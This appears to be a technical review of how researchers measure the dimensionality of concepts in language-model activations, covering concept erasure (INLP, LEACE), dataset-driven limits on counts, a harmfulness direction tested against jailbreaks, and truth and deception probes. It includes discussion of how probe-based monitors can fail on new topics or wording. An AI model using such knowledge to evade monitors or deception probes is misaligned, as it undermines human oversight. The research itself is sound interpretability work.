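Take activations with two entries and two equally common classes whose averages differ by (1, 0). Within each class, both entries are normally distributed with variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.8. The second entry has the same average in both classes, so it predicts nothing by itself. It does share most of its noise with the first entry, so a probe can use it to cancel that noise. With Σ as the covariance within each class, the best probe is

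$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\delta \propto (1,\ -0.8)$$

Its class averages lie 1.67 standard deviations apart, compared with 1 for a probe that uses only the first entry.

INLP deletes the direction (1, −0.8), which leaves the perpendicular direction (0.8, 1). Along this direction, the class averages differ by 0.8 and the standard deviation is 1.71, so a second probe still finds a separation of 0.47. If we delete the difference in means instead, only the second entry remains, and it has the same distribution in both classes.

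| Direction deleted | Separation left (standard deviations) | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.67 | 80% |
| Best probe, (1, −0.8) | 0.47 | 59% |
| Difference in means, (1, 0) | 0 | 50% |

INLP takes a second round, which removes the only direction left in the space, so it gives a count of two. Removing the difference in means gives a count of one. The counts differ because INLP removes the direction that its classifier uses to separate the classes best, and removing that direction may not make every other classifier fail.

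LEACE also removes one dimension, but it changes the activations less than plain deletion does. It scores each activation with the best probe, then moves it along the difference in means by an amount that depends on the score. In this example, it replaces the first entry with its predicted value given the second entry. The average squared change is 0.61, compared with 1.25 for setting the first entry to its overall average. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other linear edit with a constant shift removes the concept with a smaller average squared change.

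The disagreement disappears in other coordinates. Suppose a second model replaces the first entry with the first minus 0.8 times the second, and leaves the second unchanged. This loses no information, and any linear probe on one model has an exact equivalent on the other. But the second model's entries are uncorrelated, so the best probe points along the difference in means and INLP stops after one round.

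Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*. In their construction, the label is the sign of a number *S*, and the activation has entries *S* + *aN* and *N*, where *N* is unrelated noise. INLP's count is one if *a* is zero and two otherwise. Whatever the value of *a*, the label depends only on *S*, and one well-chosen edit removes it. Jin and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that an invertible map of this kind can change a network's activations without changing its outputs, so INLP can return different counts for models that behave identically.

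The count can exceed the number of dimensions in the data. Jin and colleagues applied the procedure from the video study to artificial activations with four entries, where two of the underlying numbers encoded an angle. With 4,000 examples and no mixing, all 20 runs stopped after one round. With *a* = 1, the runs averaged 5.75 rounds, even though they were capped at eight. The video study's method counts two dimensions per round for an angle, which would give more than 11 dimensions for data that have four. This happens because later probes can point partly along directions that earlier rounds have already deleted.

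They saw the same sensitivity in V-JEPA2, a video model, using labels for whether a hand is touching an object. A probe's AUROC was 0.82 before any deletion. After ten deletions, newly trained probes averaged 0.67 when the deletions were made in the original coordinates and 0.78 when they were made in remixed ones.

One remedy is to rescale the activations first so that their covariance is the same in every direction. The result then no longer depends on the original coordinates, but for a yes-or-no concept the count becomes uninformative. After rescaling, the best least-squares probe always points along the difference in means, so with unlimited data the procedure stops after one round for any concept a linear probe can detect.

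### What the extra rounds find

Like correlated noise, redundant copies of a signal can add rounds to INLP. Suppose an activation has 20 entries, each equal to the label, +1 or −1, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each entry alone classifies almost perfectly, so there are 20 perpendicular directions that predict the concept. The best probe weights all 20 entries equally and points along the difference in means, so INLP with this probe stops after one round. If each probe uses only one entry, INLP takes 20 rounds.

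The concept is redundant in these activations in the engineer's sense, because a monitor could lose 19 of the entries and still work. Yet deleting a single direction removes the concept completely. Counts of 20 and one both correctly describe the same data, and neither implies that the concept has 20 separate parts.

Extra rounds can also pick up features that accompany the concept but aren't part of it. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) trained a probe in a setting designed to help it learn only the concept's own features, and it still gave weight to others. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) give an example of the consequence in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*. If "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, the choice of verb predicts grammatical number. A procedure that deletes directions until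 nothing predicts number must then also delete the verb's identity, so its count includes directions that represent the verb rather than number.

INLP is still useful for finding several perpendicular directions that each predict a label. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) use a variant for this purpose in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, though they acknowledge that INLP is not ideal for erasure.

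### Held-out data

One deletion is guaranteed to be enough only for the data used to calculate the class averages. As He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a probe trained on the same data after LEACE scores at chance by construction, so its score doesn't show whether the deletion works on new data.

After a direction is deleted, a new probe can still find the concept in held-out data because the direction was estimated imprecisely, which is easy to mistake for evidence that the concept has more dimensions. Jin and colleagues generated activations with 1,024 independent entries and a label that depended only on the first, so the concept had exactly one dimension. They estimated the difference in means from one sample, deleted it, and then trained and tested a new probe on separate samples. The new probe's AUROC was 0.881 when the estimate used 100 examples and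 0.572 when it used 8,000.

Sampling noise explains the difference. With 50 examples per class, the noise in the estimated difference in means is about four times as long as the true difference, so the deletion mostly removes a random direction. With 4,000 per class, the noise is less than half as long as the true difference. A researcher who kept deleting directions because the held-out probe still worked would be counting estimation errors as dimensions of the concept. Repeating the test with larger samples helps to distinguish these errors from a real second direction, because only the errors shrink as the sample grows.

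Testing on the whole dataset can also miss information that remains within subgroups. He et al. used LEACE to erase the presence of a chest tube from representations of chest X-rays. Tubes are much more common among patients with a collapsed lung, the condition the X-rays were meant to detect. After erasure, the average representations with and without a tube matched across all patients in the fitting data, but a classifier could still detect the tube among held-out patients with the same diagnosis. Similarly, a concept that seems to be erased from a mixed collection of texts may still be detectable within one topic.

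### Nonlinear probes

When two classes have the same average, only linear probes trained with a convex loss are guaranteed to fail. In the earlier example of two speakers who may be lying, conversations with exactly one liar occupy two opposite corners of a square and the rest occupy the other two, so both classes average to the centre. The removal count is zero because there is no difference in means to delete. But the two directions together determine the label, and a small neural network could learn it. A single direction can also be right 75% of the time, but logistic regression wouldn't find it because a constant guess already minimises its loss.

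In the GloVe experiment, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the experiment, the accuracy was 81.6% after they deleted the difference in means. Linear classifiers could no longer recover gender after either deletion, but most of the gender information remained.

One nonlinear probe isn't a sufficient test either, because another kind may detect what it misses. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) erases concepts with a nonlinear method and then tries to recover them with three other kinds of classifier. On short biographies, all three predicted gender 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the more common gender would. This is much stronger evidence of removal than a failed linear probe, but it covers only the classifiers tried. Belrose and colleagues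 conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier while preserving the rest of the activation, unless researchers know in detail how the data was generated.

### Testing what the model uses

Neither count shows whether the model relies on the directions. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) tested this by deleting the directions from BERT and comparing the drop in accuracy with the drop from deleting the same number of random directions. BERT predicted words with 94.1% accuracy before any deletion. The last two columns give its accuracy afterwards.

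| Property | Method | Projections | Targeted deletion | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (41 values) | INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed part of speech (45 values) | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Broad part of speech (12 values) | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For the first two properties, INLP did less damage than random deletions, so its effect can't be attributed to removing the grammar it targeted. Deleting hundreds of directions leaves little of the activation intact, whichever directions are chosen. LEACE did more damage than its random control for all three properties. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the correct labels back to the edited activations, accuracy rose to about 97% with LEACE for every property, but to only 87% with INLP for grammatical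 relations.

Another test is to change a concept's value, which can distinguish concepts that take up the same number of dimensions. Guerner and colleagues used LEACE to find a one-dimensional subspace for whether an English verb is singular or plural, and another for grammatical gender in French. Moving activations along the first subspace controlled whether two language models produced a singular or plural verb. Moving them along the second didn't control gender.

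Even after an intervention removes a concept's direction at one layer, the model can recover the information later. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to remove one direction encoding how extended a galaxy is. On held-out galaxies, the share of variation that a linear probe could explain (R²) fell from 0.903 to about zero. Right after the next attention step, a new probe reached 0.909, almost the same as without the deletion. The direction held all the information a linear probe could use at that layer, but the model could restore it from what remained.

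Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer in turn, fitting each edit to activations that the earlier edits have changed. When they removed part-of-speech information from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model this way, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Deleting random subspaces of the same rank at every layer left the error at 0.69.

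## How the dataset sets the measured dimension

A dimension count describes the activations that a particular dataset produces. If the texts are alike, the count can be low even in a model that uses many dimensions for the concept. Neither collecting more texts of the same kind nor using a better estimator corrects this.

### How simple texts lower the count

Suppose a researcher writes 1,000 statements by combining 10 templates, 50 names and two labels, true and false, and each activation is the sum of one vector for the template, one for the name and one for the label. After centring, the template vectors span at most 9 dimensions, the name vectors at most 49 and the label vectors at most 1, so the activations span at most 59, whether the model's width is 512 or 4,096. Activations in real models also depend on particular combinations of template, name and label, which can raise the limit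 to 999. If those effects are weak, though, the spectrum has a tail of small eigenvalues and at most 59 large ones, a limit set by how many templates and names the researcher chose.

Paired sentences that differ in one word restrict the count further. Suppose every pair replaces "honest" with "crooked" in a sentence of *n* tokens, and the researcher averages the tokens' vectors before the first layer runs. The other tokens cancel, so the difference between the two sentences is

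$$\frac{e_{\text{honest}} - e_{\text{crooked}}}{n}$$

where *e* is the vector for a word. Every pair gives the same direction, so the differences have a dimension of exactly one. Replacing "table" with "chair" would give the same result. In later layers the model combines the word with its context and the differences vary more, but they still share whatever the model computes from the word alone. Pairing does remove unrelated differences between the classes, so it is worth keeping, provided the pairs express the concept in many different words.

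As described earlier, a dataset with two labels leaves only one dimension for separating the classes. Less obviously, a dataset on a single topic can't show whether the direction that separates the classes changes from one topic to the next.

### A bound from neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced the same problem with recordings from animals. When they record from dozens or hundreds of neurons during a repeated task, a few dimensions often account for most of the variance. In *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017) collected 20 experiments with this pattern and asked how much of the low dimensionality was due to the simplicity of the tasks.

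Their main example is a monkey reaching for a target. The reach lasts a time *T*, and the pattern of activity needs a time τ to change appreciably, so it can turn into a new dimension only about *T*/τ times. If the monkey reaches in all directions, the same argument applies to the angle, which covers 2π radians, with Δ as the change in angle that produces an appreciably different pattern. Each factor carries a constant of √(2/π), and their product is the *neural task complexity*:

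$$\mathrm{NTC} = \frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{T}{\tau}\cdot\frac{2\pi}{\Delta} = \frac{4T}{\tau\Delta}$$

Gao and colleagues prove that the participation ratio *D* of the trial-averaged activity of *M* neurons satisfies

$$D \le \min(M, \mathrm{NTC})$$

They applied this to two monkeys that reached for targets in eight directions. For the first monkey, *T* was 600 milliseconds, τ was 126 milliseconds and Δ was 1.82 radians, which gives a bound of 10.5. The measured dimension was 7.1, from 109 neurons. For the second monkey, the bound was 8.6 and the measured dimension was 4.6, from 42 neurons. If the unrecorded neurons behave like the recorded ones, recording all of the roughly 500 million neurons in the motor cortex could not raise the first monkey's measured dimension above 10.5. In line with this, the measured dimension barely changed when the team discarded up to two thirds of the neurons,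 but it fell when they analysed shorter stretches of the movement.

A measured dimension close to the number of neurons therefore suggests that the experimenter should record more neurons, and a dimension close to the task bound suggests that the task is too simple to reveal more. Only a dimension far below both is evidence about the brain. Gao and colleagues conclude that the task and the smoothness of the activity limited the dimension in both monkeys, although the measured 4.6 is only about half the bound of 8.6, which leaves some room for other causes. They also describe a fast-changing circuit whose dimension stays far below the bound because its connections amplify activity in only a few dimensions.

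For a language model, the task bound is the one that matters. For *P* stimuli, it is *P*, or *P* − 1 after centring. The 59 in the example above is a tighter bound of the same type. A researcher can often work out a tighter bound like this from the design of a dataset before running the model.

Changing the stimuli can also change the whole spectrum. *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019) reports that when mice viewed natural images, the variance of their neural responses along the *n*-th principal component fell as 1/*n*. The researchers' theory predicted a steeper fall for sets of images with fewer dimensions, and their experiments confirmed it. The exponent greatly affects the measured dimension. Over 1,000 components, a spectrum that falls as 1/*n* has a participation ratio of 34, compared with 5.4 for one that falls as 1/*n*^1.5. The images did not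 fully determine the response spectrum, since the 1/*n* pattern persisted after the researchers evened out the images' own spectrum.

The figure for natural images is now in dispute. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) found, with new statistical tools, that the later components fall off faster than 1/*n*, which makes the representation substantially lower-dimensional. Whether simpler images evoke fewer dimensions than natural ones is a separate question.

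### A toy model with many topics

In a hypothetical example, a dataset covers *m* topics, such as medicine, sport and finance. Within each topic, the researcher computes the difference in means between texts with the concept and texts without it, and scales it to a unit vector. Every pair of these vectors has the same cosine similarity *r*.

The eigenvalues for these vectors come from the *m* × *m* table of their cosines, which has 1 on the diagonal and *r* everywhere else. The eigenvalues add up to *m*, the sum of the diagonal, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries, *m* + *m*(*m* − 1)*r*². The participation ratio is therefore

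$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{m^2}{m + m(m-1)r^2} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)r^2}$$

If the directions for any two topics have a cosine *r* of 0.3, the measured dimension is 1 for one topic, 5.5 for ten and 9.2 for fifty, and it levels off at 1/*r*², or 11.1, as the number of topics grows. Two researchers who each studied a different single topic would both report a dimension of 1, but their directions would have a cosine of only 0.3.

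To see what this means for a probe, suppose the class averages lie 4 standard deviations apart within each topic, the scatter is normal and equal in all directions, and the cut-off sits midway between the classes. A probe is then right 98% of the time on its own topic and 73% of the time on another one. The average of ten topics' directions does better. Its cosine with each of the ten is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)r}{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{3.7}{10}} \approx 0.61$$

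so it is right 89% of the time on those topics. On an eleventh topic its cosine is 0.49 and it is right 84% of the time. Training on ten topics instead of one therefore costs about 9 percentage points on the original topic and gains about 11 on a new one. Researchers have seen losses of this kind when they move probes between different kinds of lying.

We can't tell from the participation ratio whether averaging will work. Suppose a second model represents the concept in exactly 11 dimensions, with the topics' vectors pointing in random directions within them. The average squared cosine between two vectors is then 1/11, almost the same as 0.3². Because the participation ratio depends only on the squared cosines, its curve is nearly the same for both models. The models differ in how much of a new topic's vector lies in the subspace spanned by the topics already studied, which the table gives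 as a share of the vector's squared length.

| Topics studied | Participation ratio, either model | Share of a new topic's vector, equal cosines of 0.3 | Share of a new topic's vector, 11 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 5.5 | 24% | 91% |
| 50 | 9.2 | 29% | 100% |
| No limit | about 11 | 30% | 100% |

In the model with equal cosines, every topic has a component in common with the others and a component of its own. New topics therefore add new directions without limit, and the participation ratio levels off only because the common component dominates it. In the 11-dimensional model, new topics stop adding directions after the eleventh. But the topics have no common component, so the average direction has an expected cosine of zero with a new topic and is useless as a monitor.

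Subtracting the average of the topic vectors before recalculating the participation ratio separates the two cases. In the model with equal cosines, this removes the common component and leaves *m* − 1 equal eigenvalues, so the participation ratio is 9 for ten topics and 49 for fifty, and it keeps rising as topics are added. In the 11-dimensional model, subtracting the average makes little difference once there are many topics.

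### The levelling-off test

The toy model suggests a test that works on real data. Researchers can measure the dimension on one topic, then add topics, templates and sources of text to see whether it levels off. If the measured dimension is still rising after all the data have been used, the dataset set the limit and the result is only a lower bound. If it levels off, it may be a property of the model, at least for texts like the ones tested.

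The total number of texts should stay fixed, because a larger sample raises most dimension counts. Osman and colleagues kept it fixed in their study of final words. They also drew the passages for each setting four times and found that the estimates hardly depended on the draw. The order in which topics are added also matters. *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* varied the complexity of a stimulus by combining between 1 and 12 neighbouring orientations of a striped pattern. It averaged the dimension over all sets of neighbouring orientations and plotted the count expected by chance beside it.

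The measured dimension can level off as more examples of the same tasks are added, even if the concept has more dimensions. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* gives conditions for recovering a concept's subspace from several tasks in an idealised linear model. In this setting, each task contributes one vector, so *T* tasks reveal at most *T* dimensions, however many examples each task has. A plateau as examples are added therefore shows only that the sample is large enough for those tasks.

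Nearest-neighbour estimates have a plateau of their own. In the data of Osman and colleagues, the estimate rose with the number of nouns and then stabilised. With *s* passages per noun and *k* neighbours, at least a share

$$1 - \frac{s-1}{k}$$

of each passage's neighbours must end in a different noun. For *k* = 512, this is 99.4% with 2,500 nouns and 99.8% with 5,000, so the extra nouns hardly change the neighbourhoods. Osman and colleagues take the plateau as a sign that the estimate for nouns is stable. It is stable for English Wikipedia, which supplied all the passages. They point out that texts from a technical field may cluster more tightly than general ones, which could change the estimate again.

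Some measured dimensions have not levelled off as the dataset grew. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) used the differences between translations of the same sentence to measure the subspace that represents which language a text is in. The subspace's effective dimension grew with the number of languages and reached 50% of the model's width. Each measurement covered all the languages its model was trained on, so the model changed along with the dataset, and the growth may partly reflect what each model had learned.

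Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the test in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*. They divided general-knowledge questions into 13 types, added one type at a time, and estimated the intrinsic dimension of the path that a model's last-token activation follows as it writes an answer. The dimension rose as they added types, but more slowly in models whose vocabulary vectors had a higher dimension. However, they computed the dimension separately for each question before aggregating the results. If they aggregated by averaging, adding a type would raise the result only when its answers had a higher dimension than the average of the earlier ones. The curve would then reflect which questions they added last rather than the effect of combining different types.

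### Texts with adjustable variety

The clearest evidence from language models comes from *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong et al., 2024), which changed the variety of its texts and kept almost everything else the same. The study generated 17-word sentences from a fixed pattern with 12 open slots. Each slot was filled from a list of 50 words of one kind, such as qualities, nationalities, jobs or animals. In the most varied dataset, the 12 words were chosen independently. The other datasets tied neighbouring slots together in groups of two, three or four, which left 6, 4 or 3 independent choices per sentence. Each word's frequency stayed the same across the datasets.

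One study measured the last-token activations of nine Pythia, Llama and Mistral models on samples of 10,000 sentences. It estimated the intrinsic dimension with TwoNN and counted the principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance. Both measures rose with the number of independent word choices in a sentence. In the trained Pythia models, going from 3 choices to 12 raised the intrinsic dimension by about 25. Each comparison kept the model, sentence length and vocabulary the same, so the difference came from how freely the words combined.

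The researchers then shuffled the words within each sentence to destroy the meaning. The intrinsic dimension collapsed to a narrow range, while the number of principal components rose. They also measured each dataset's surface variety by compressing it with gzip, a standard file-compression program. In seven of the nine models, the number of principal components closely followed the compressed size (rank correlations of 0.86 to 1.0), whereas the intrinsic dimension was nearly unrelated to it in most models. Lee and colleagues conclude that the number of principal components reflects variety in wording and the intrinsic dimension reflects variety in meaning. The correlations rest on only eight kinds of dataset (four levels of variety, each with and without shuffling), so their exact sizes mean little.

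New templates may raise a principal-component count only because they add new wording, which complicates the levelling-off test. To check for this, a researcher can shuffle the words in the small and the large dataset and measure both again. If the count rises as much from the small dataset to the large one after shuffling, the increase is not evidence that the concept has more dimensions.

The number of principal components depends on the model's width as well as the dataset. For the same sentences, it grew in proportion to width, while the intrinsic dimension stayed in the tens. Two studies that use identical texts can therefore report very different numbers of principal components because one uses a wider model.

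*Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, a blog post by tailcalled (2024), describes a smaller experiment on how many dimensions single texts use. Tailcalled took the vectors that Llama-3-8B produced at every layer and token of one text, found their leading directions, and restricted every layer's contribution to the first *n* of them. Tailcalled then looked for the smallest *n* at which the model gave the text as high a probability as it had without the restriction. For a short passage about the meaning of life, that *n* was 1,886 of the 4,096 dimensions.

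The model used different directions for different texts. Among four texts, the overlap between any two subspaces was within about 1% of the overlap expected for random subspaces of the same sizes. Two random subspaces of 1,886 dimensions would have an overlap of about 870. Across 1,291 texts that the model generated, even the least-used direction was in the subspaces of about half the texts. A dataset of similar texts could therefore miss many of the dimensions that the model uses for other texts.

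The post reports this as a null result from a few days' work, and the figure of 1,886 dimensions needs caution because the length of the text may have determined much of it. The passage has roughly 70 tokens, which at 32 layers gives about 2,300 vectors, and the subspace they span can't have more dimensions than that.

### What the words alone reveal

A dataset can also make a concept look simple if its two classes use different vocabularies. Abdelwahab and colleagues found this in their ambition dataset. A probe trained on the average of each sentence's token embeddings, which depends only on which tokens appear and how often, was 87% accurate. The best last-token probe in their table for Llama-3-8B, which used activations after all 32 layers, was 92% accurate.

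The probe at the embedding layer amounts to a list of words with a score for each:

$$w^\top\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j\Big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top e_j$$

The score *w*ᵀ*e*ⱼ depends only on the token, so the probe ignores word order and context. The team told GPT-4o to match the template's sentence structure in both texts of a pair, but individual words can still reveal the label. In the pair about social-media followers, for example, only the ambitious text contains "aim". If this word is more common in ambitious texts across the dataset, a probe can use it to predict the label without detecting the concept of ambition.

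The word list is a better baseline for the probe than the 50% guessing rate. A probe with 80 dimensions is 80% accurate at layer 15, which is better than guessing but worse than the word list. The low-dimensional signal in the activations may partly reflect vocabulary, so a monitor built on it could fail on texts that express ambition in other words.

Abdelwahab and colleagues argue that longer texts show the model doing more than this. For each concept, they generated 50 stories with three ten-sentence paragraphs and two linking sentences. Only the linking sentences expressed the concept. At layer 13, the last-token probe's output rose above 0.5 in the linking sentences and fell below it elsewhere. This pattern disappeared when they used a running average of the layer's activations since the start of the story.

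The result shows that the last-token probe follows the current sentence. It is weaker evidence against a vocabulary-based explanation, because averaging over a whole story dilutes any signal from two sentences, whatever its source. A fairer baseline would average the embedding-layer vectors of the current sentence only. If that baseline also rose in the linking sentences, word choice could explain the pattern.

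The paper acknowledges that one language model wrote all the examples from the same prompt, so the test texts may be too similar to the training texts to show how the probe handles new material. Using a single model also affects a dimension count, because its texts may vary in fewer ways than texts that people write.

### Controls to report

A study that reports that a concept takes up few dimensions should give readers enough information to judge whether the dataset forced that result. The following controls address the problems above.

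- **The largest count the data allow.** State the number of labels, topics, templates, sources and distinct texts, and calculate the bound that follows from them. A count of 50 means little if the design allows only 59.
- **The curve as variety grows.** Plot the count against the number of topics or sources at a fixed total number of texts, averaged over many selections of topics.
- **New topics.** Leave out one topic at a time and report how much of its difference in means lies in the subspace found from the others. Report the cosine with their average direction too, since the toy model shows that the two can disagree.
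- **Words alone.** Train a probe on averaged embedding-layer vectors and report its accuracy next to that of the main probe.
- **Shuffled words.** Repeat the count on the same texts with their words in random order.
- **Matched comparisons.** Before ranking two concepts by dimension, give both datasets the same number of distinct words, topics and texts per topic. When Osman and colleagues matched nouns and prepositions in this way, the ranking reversed.
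- **Varied negatives.** Give each topic its own texts without the concept. If all topics share one negative class, whatever is peculiar to it enters every direction.

Collecting every instance of a concept is unrealistic, as Appapogu and colleagues note for the concept of animals, so the aim is to vary the contexts enough that the curve and the left-out topics give consistent results.

### Low counts that survive varied data

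Some estimates of dimension stay low even on varied text. Lee and colleagues repeated their measurements on The Pile, a collection that includes books, code, encyclopedia articles and social media, and again found intrinsic dimensions on the order of ten. These figures may be too low, because neighbour-based estimators tend to underestimate the dimension of high-dimensional data. Principal component analysis of the same activations gave a dimension on the order of a thousand.

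Harmfulness is the strongest candidate for a concept with one dimension. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025), the study that found a dimension of 1 at all but one layer, trained separate probes for 55 kinds of harm, from racial hatred to employment scams and weapons. Although such different topics could easily have produced different directions, a single direction accounted for 95% of the probes' combined squared length in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If the 55 weight vectors had equal lengths and equal pairwise cosines, as in the toy model, those cosines would be about 0.95.

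Shah and colleagues found evidence that the common direction affects the model's behavior. When they shifted activations along it, the success rate of one automated jailbreak method fell from 94% to 50%. Stronger shifts nearly eliminated harmful answers on a second set of jailbreaks but slightly reduced general accuracy.

The probes' negative examples weaken the case for a single dimension. Each probe learned to separate ten harmful prompts from ten ordinary instructions, and the ordinary instructions always came from the same dataset, Alpaca. Write the direction for harm *i* as *s* + *u*ᵢ, where *s* is common to all 55 and *u*ᵢ is specific to one. If the specific parts are perpendicular to *s* and to each other and have the same length, the cosine between two directions is

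$$r = \frac{\|s\|^2}{\|s\|^2 + \|u\|^2}$$

A cosine of 0.95 requires *s* to be about 4.4 times as long as *u*ᵢ. The common part contains whatever all the harmful prompts share, which could include harmfulness itself, and every other difference between the two datasets, such as style and typical length. The experiment can't separate harmfulness from these other differences, so the 55 topics give less variety than you might expect from 55 topics.

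Two further results fit this concern. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out prompts from the original datasets, but their combined prediction averaged 65% when the harmful prompts came from another benchmark and the safe ones were school mathematics problems. After the researchers removed each probe's direction, new probes still classified the prompts accurately. The new probes were nearly parallel to one another, with one direction accounting for at least 84% of their squared length at every layer.

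Training each probe with a harmless counterpart specific to its harm would test the result directly. The weapons probe could be trained to distinguish requests to build a weapon from questions about the history of weapons, and the scam probe to distinguish fraudulent job advertisements from genuine ones. If the 55 directions still had cosines near 0.95, a difference between two datasets could no longer explain their similarity, and the low count would be good evidence that the model has a general direction for harm.

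## Truth and deception measured across many datasets

The measured geometry of truth changed as the data became more varied. Researchers began with one-line facts, where a single direction was enough to separate true statements from false ones. They have since studied negated sentences, exam questions, fiction, flattery and lies told under pressure, and probes trained on one kind of data often fail on another.

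### A single direction for simple facts

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They built datasets of short, uncontroversial statements. Each dataset covered one topic and used one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "x is larger than y". In the two larger models, the first two principal components separated true statements from false ones. The datasets made this likely because their statements varied little except in truth. When Ying and colleagues later plotted more varied data, true and false statements overlapped in the leading components.

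A truth probe might only detect whether a text is probable. Marks and Tegmark checked this with negated statements, which can be probable but false. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, but completing the sentence with "France" makes it false. A probe trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on some of the datasets. In the two larger models, a probe trained on comparisons of numbers was over 95% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words.

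They also shifted activations along each probe's direction while the model labelled statements as true or false. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model called a false statement true as confidently as it does a true one. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference in means from city statements and their negations scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse. Logistic regression on the same data scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified statements about as well.

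Marks and Tegmark studied only the factual truth of statements and left deception out. They also couldn't distinguish truth from related properties, such as being commonly believed.

### Negation and a second direction

A few months earlier, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) had shown that truth probes can fail on negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's small neural-network probes on a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. After training on other topics, the probes were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts but only 37–41% accurate on negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to 53–60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature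 that accompanies truth in simple affirmative sentences.

Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed an explanation in *Truth Is Universal* (2024). They describe truth with two directions, one that works for every sentence and one that reverses under negation. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. In simplified form, the activation is

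$$x = \mu + \tau g + \tau p\, s$$

where *g* is the general truth vector and *s* the polarity-sensitive one. Truth then moves the activation along *g* + *s* in affirmative sentences and along *g* − *s* in negated ones. If *g* and *s* are perpendicular, the cosine between these two directions is

$$\frac{\|g\|^2 - \|s\|^2}{\|g\|^2 + \|s\|^2}$$

The two directions are perpendicular if *g* and *s* are equally long. If *s* is longer, they point partly in opposite ways, and a probe trained on affirmative sentences labels true negated sentences as false and false ones as true.

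All of these patterns occur at different depths of the same model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both vectors across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive vector explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general one about 0.1. If these shares are proportional to squared length, the cosine between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements is about −0.6. At layer 12 the shares were equal, which gives a cosine of zero, and by the middle layers the general vector dominated. Consistent with this, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements in layers 4 to 10 but generalised well in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional plane reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing.

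If we average affirmative and negated sentences separately, the truth differences span two dimensions, but the readout dimension is still 1, because a probe along *g* works for both. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier that Bürger and colleagues built from two directions. It fits one direction to truth and another to polarity, scores the activation along each, and combines the two scores with fixed weights. The combined score therefore depends on only one direction, as in any linear probe for a yes-or-no label.

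### Correct answers on different tasks

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect whether a model's own answer was correct, using seven datasets that covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. In Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, most pairs of probe directions had a cosine below 0.5. The probes for two general-knowledge datasets, TriviaQA and NQ, had a cosine above 0.7 and transferred well to each other. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59.

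"Orthogonal" is too strong for a cosine of up to 0.5. Two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so probes with a cosine of 0.3 are much more similar than chance would predict. A newer comparison, *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), found lower cosines across three question sets in five models, with most below 0.17 in absolute value and none above 0.31.

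In their more informative experiments, Azizian and colleagues left out one of the seven tasks. A probe trained on the other six did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on it directly. They then trained a probe on the seventh task but restricted it to weighted combinations of the other six tasks' directions, and this probe also did worse than the unrestricted one. Part of each task's direction therefore lies outside the subspace spanned by the others.

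*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) points out at least two explanations for a low cosine between datasets. The model may represent different kinds of error in different subspaces, or the probes may pick up each dataset's own prompt template, formatting and labelling rules. Telling these explanations apart requires data in which the kind of truth varies while the format stays as constant as possible.

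### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

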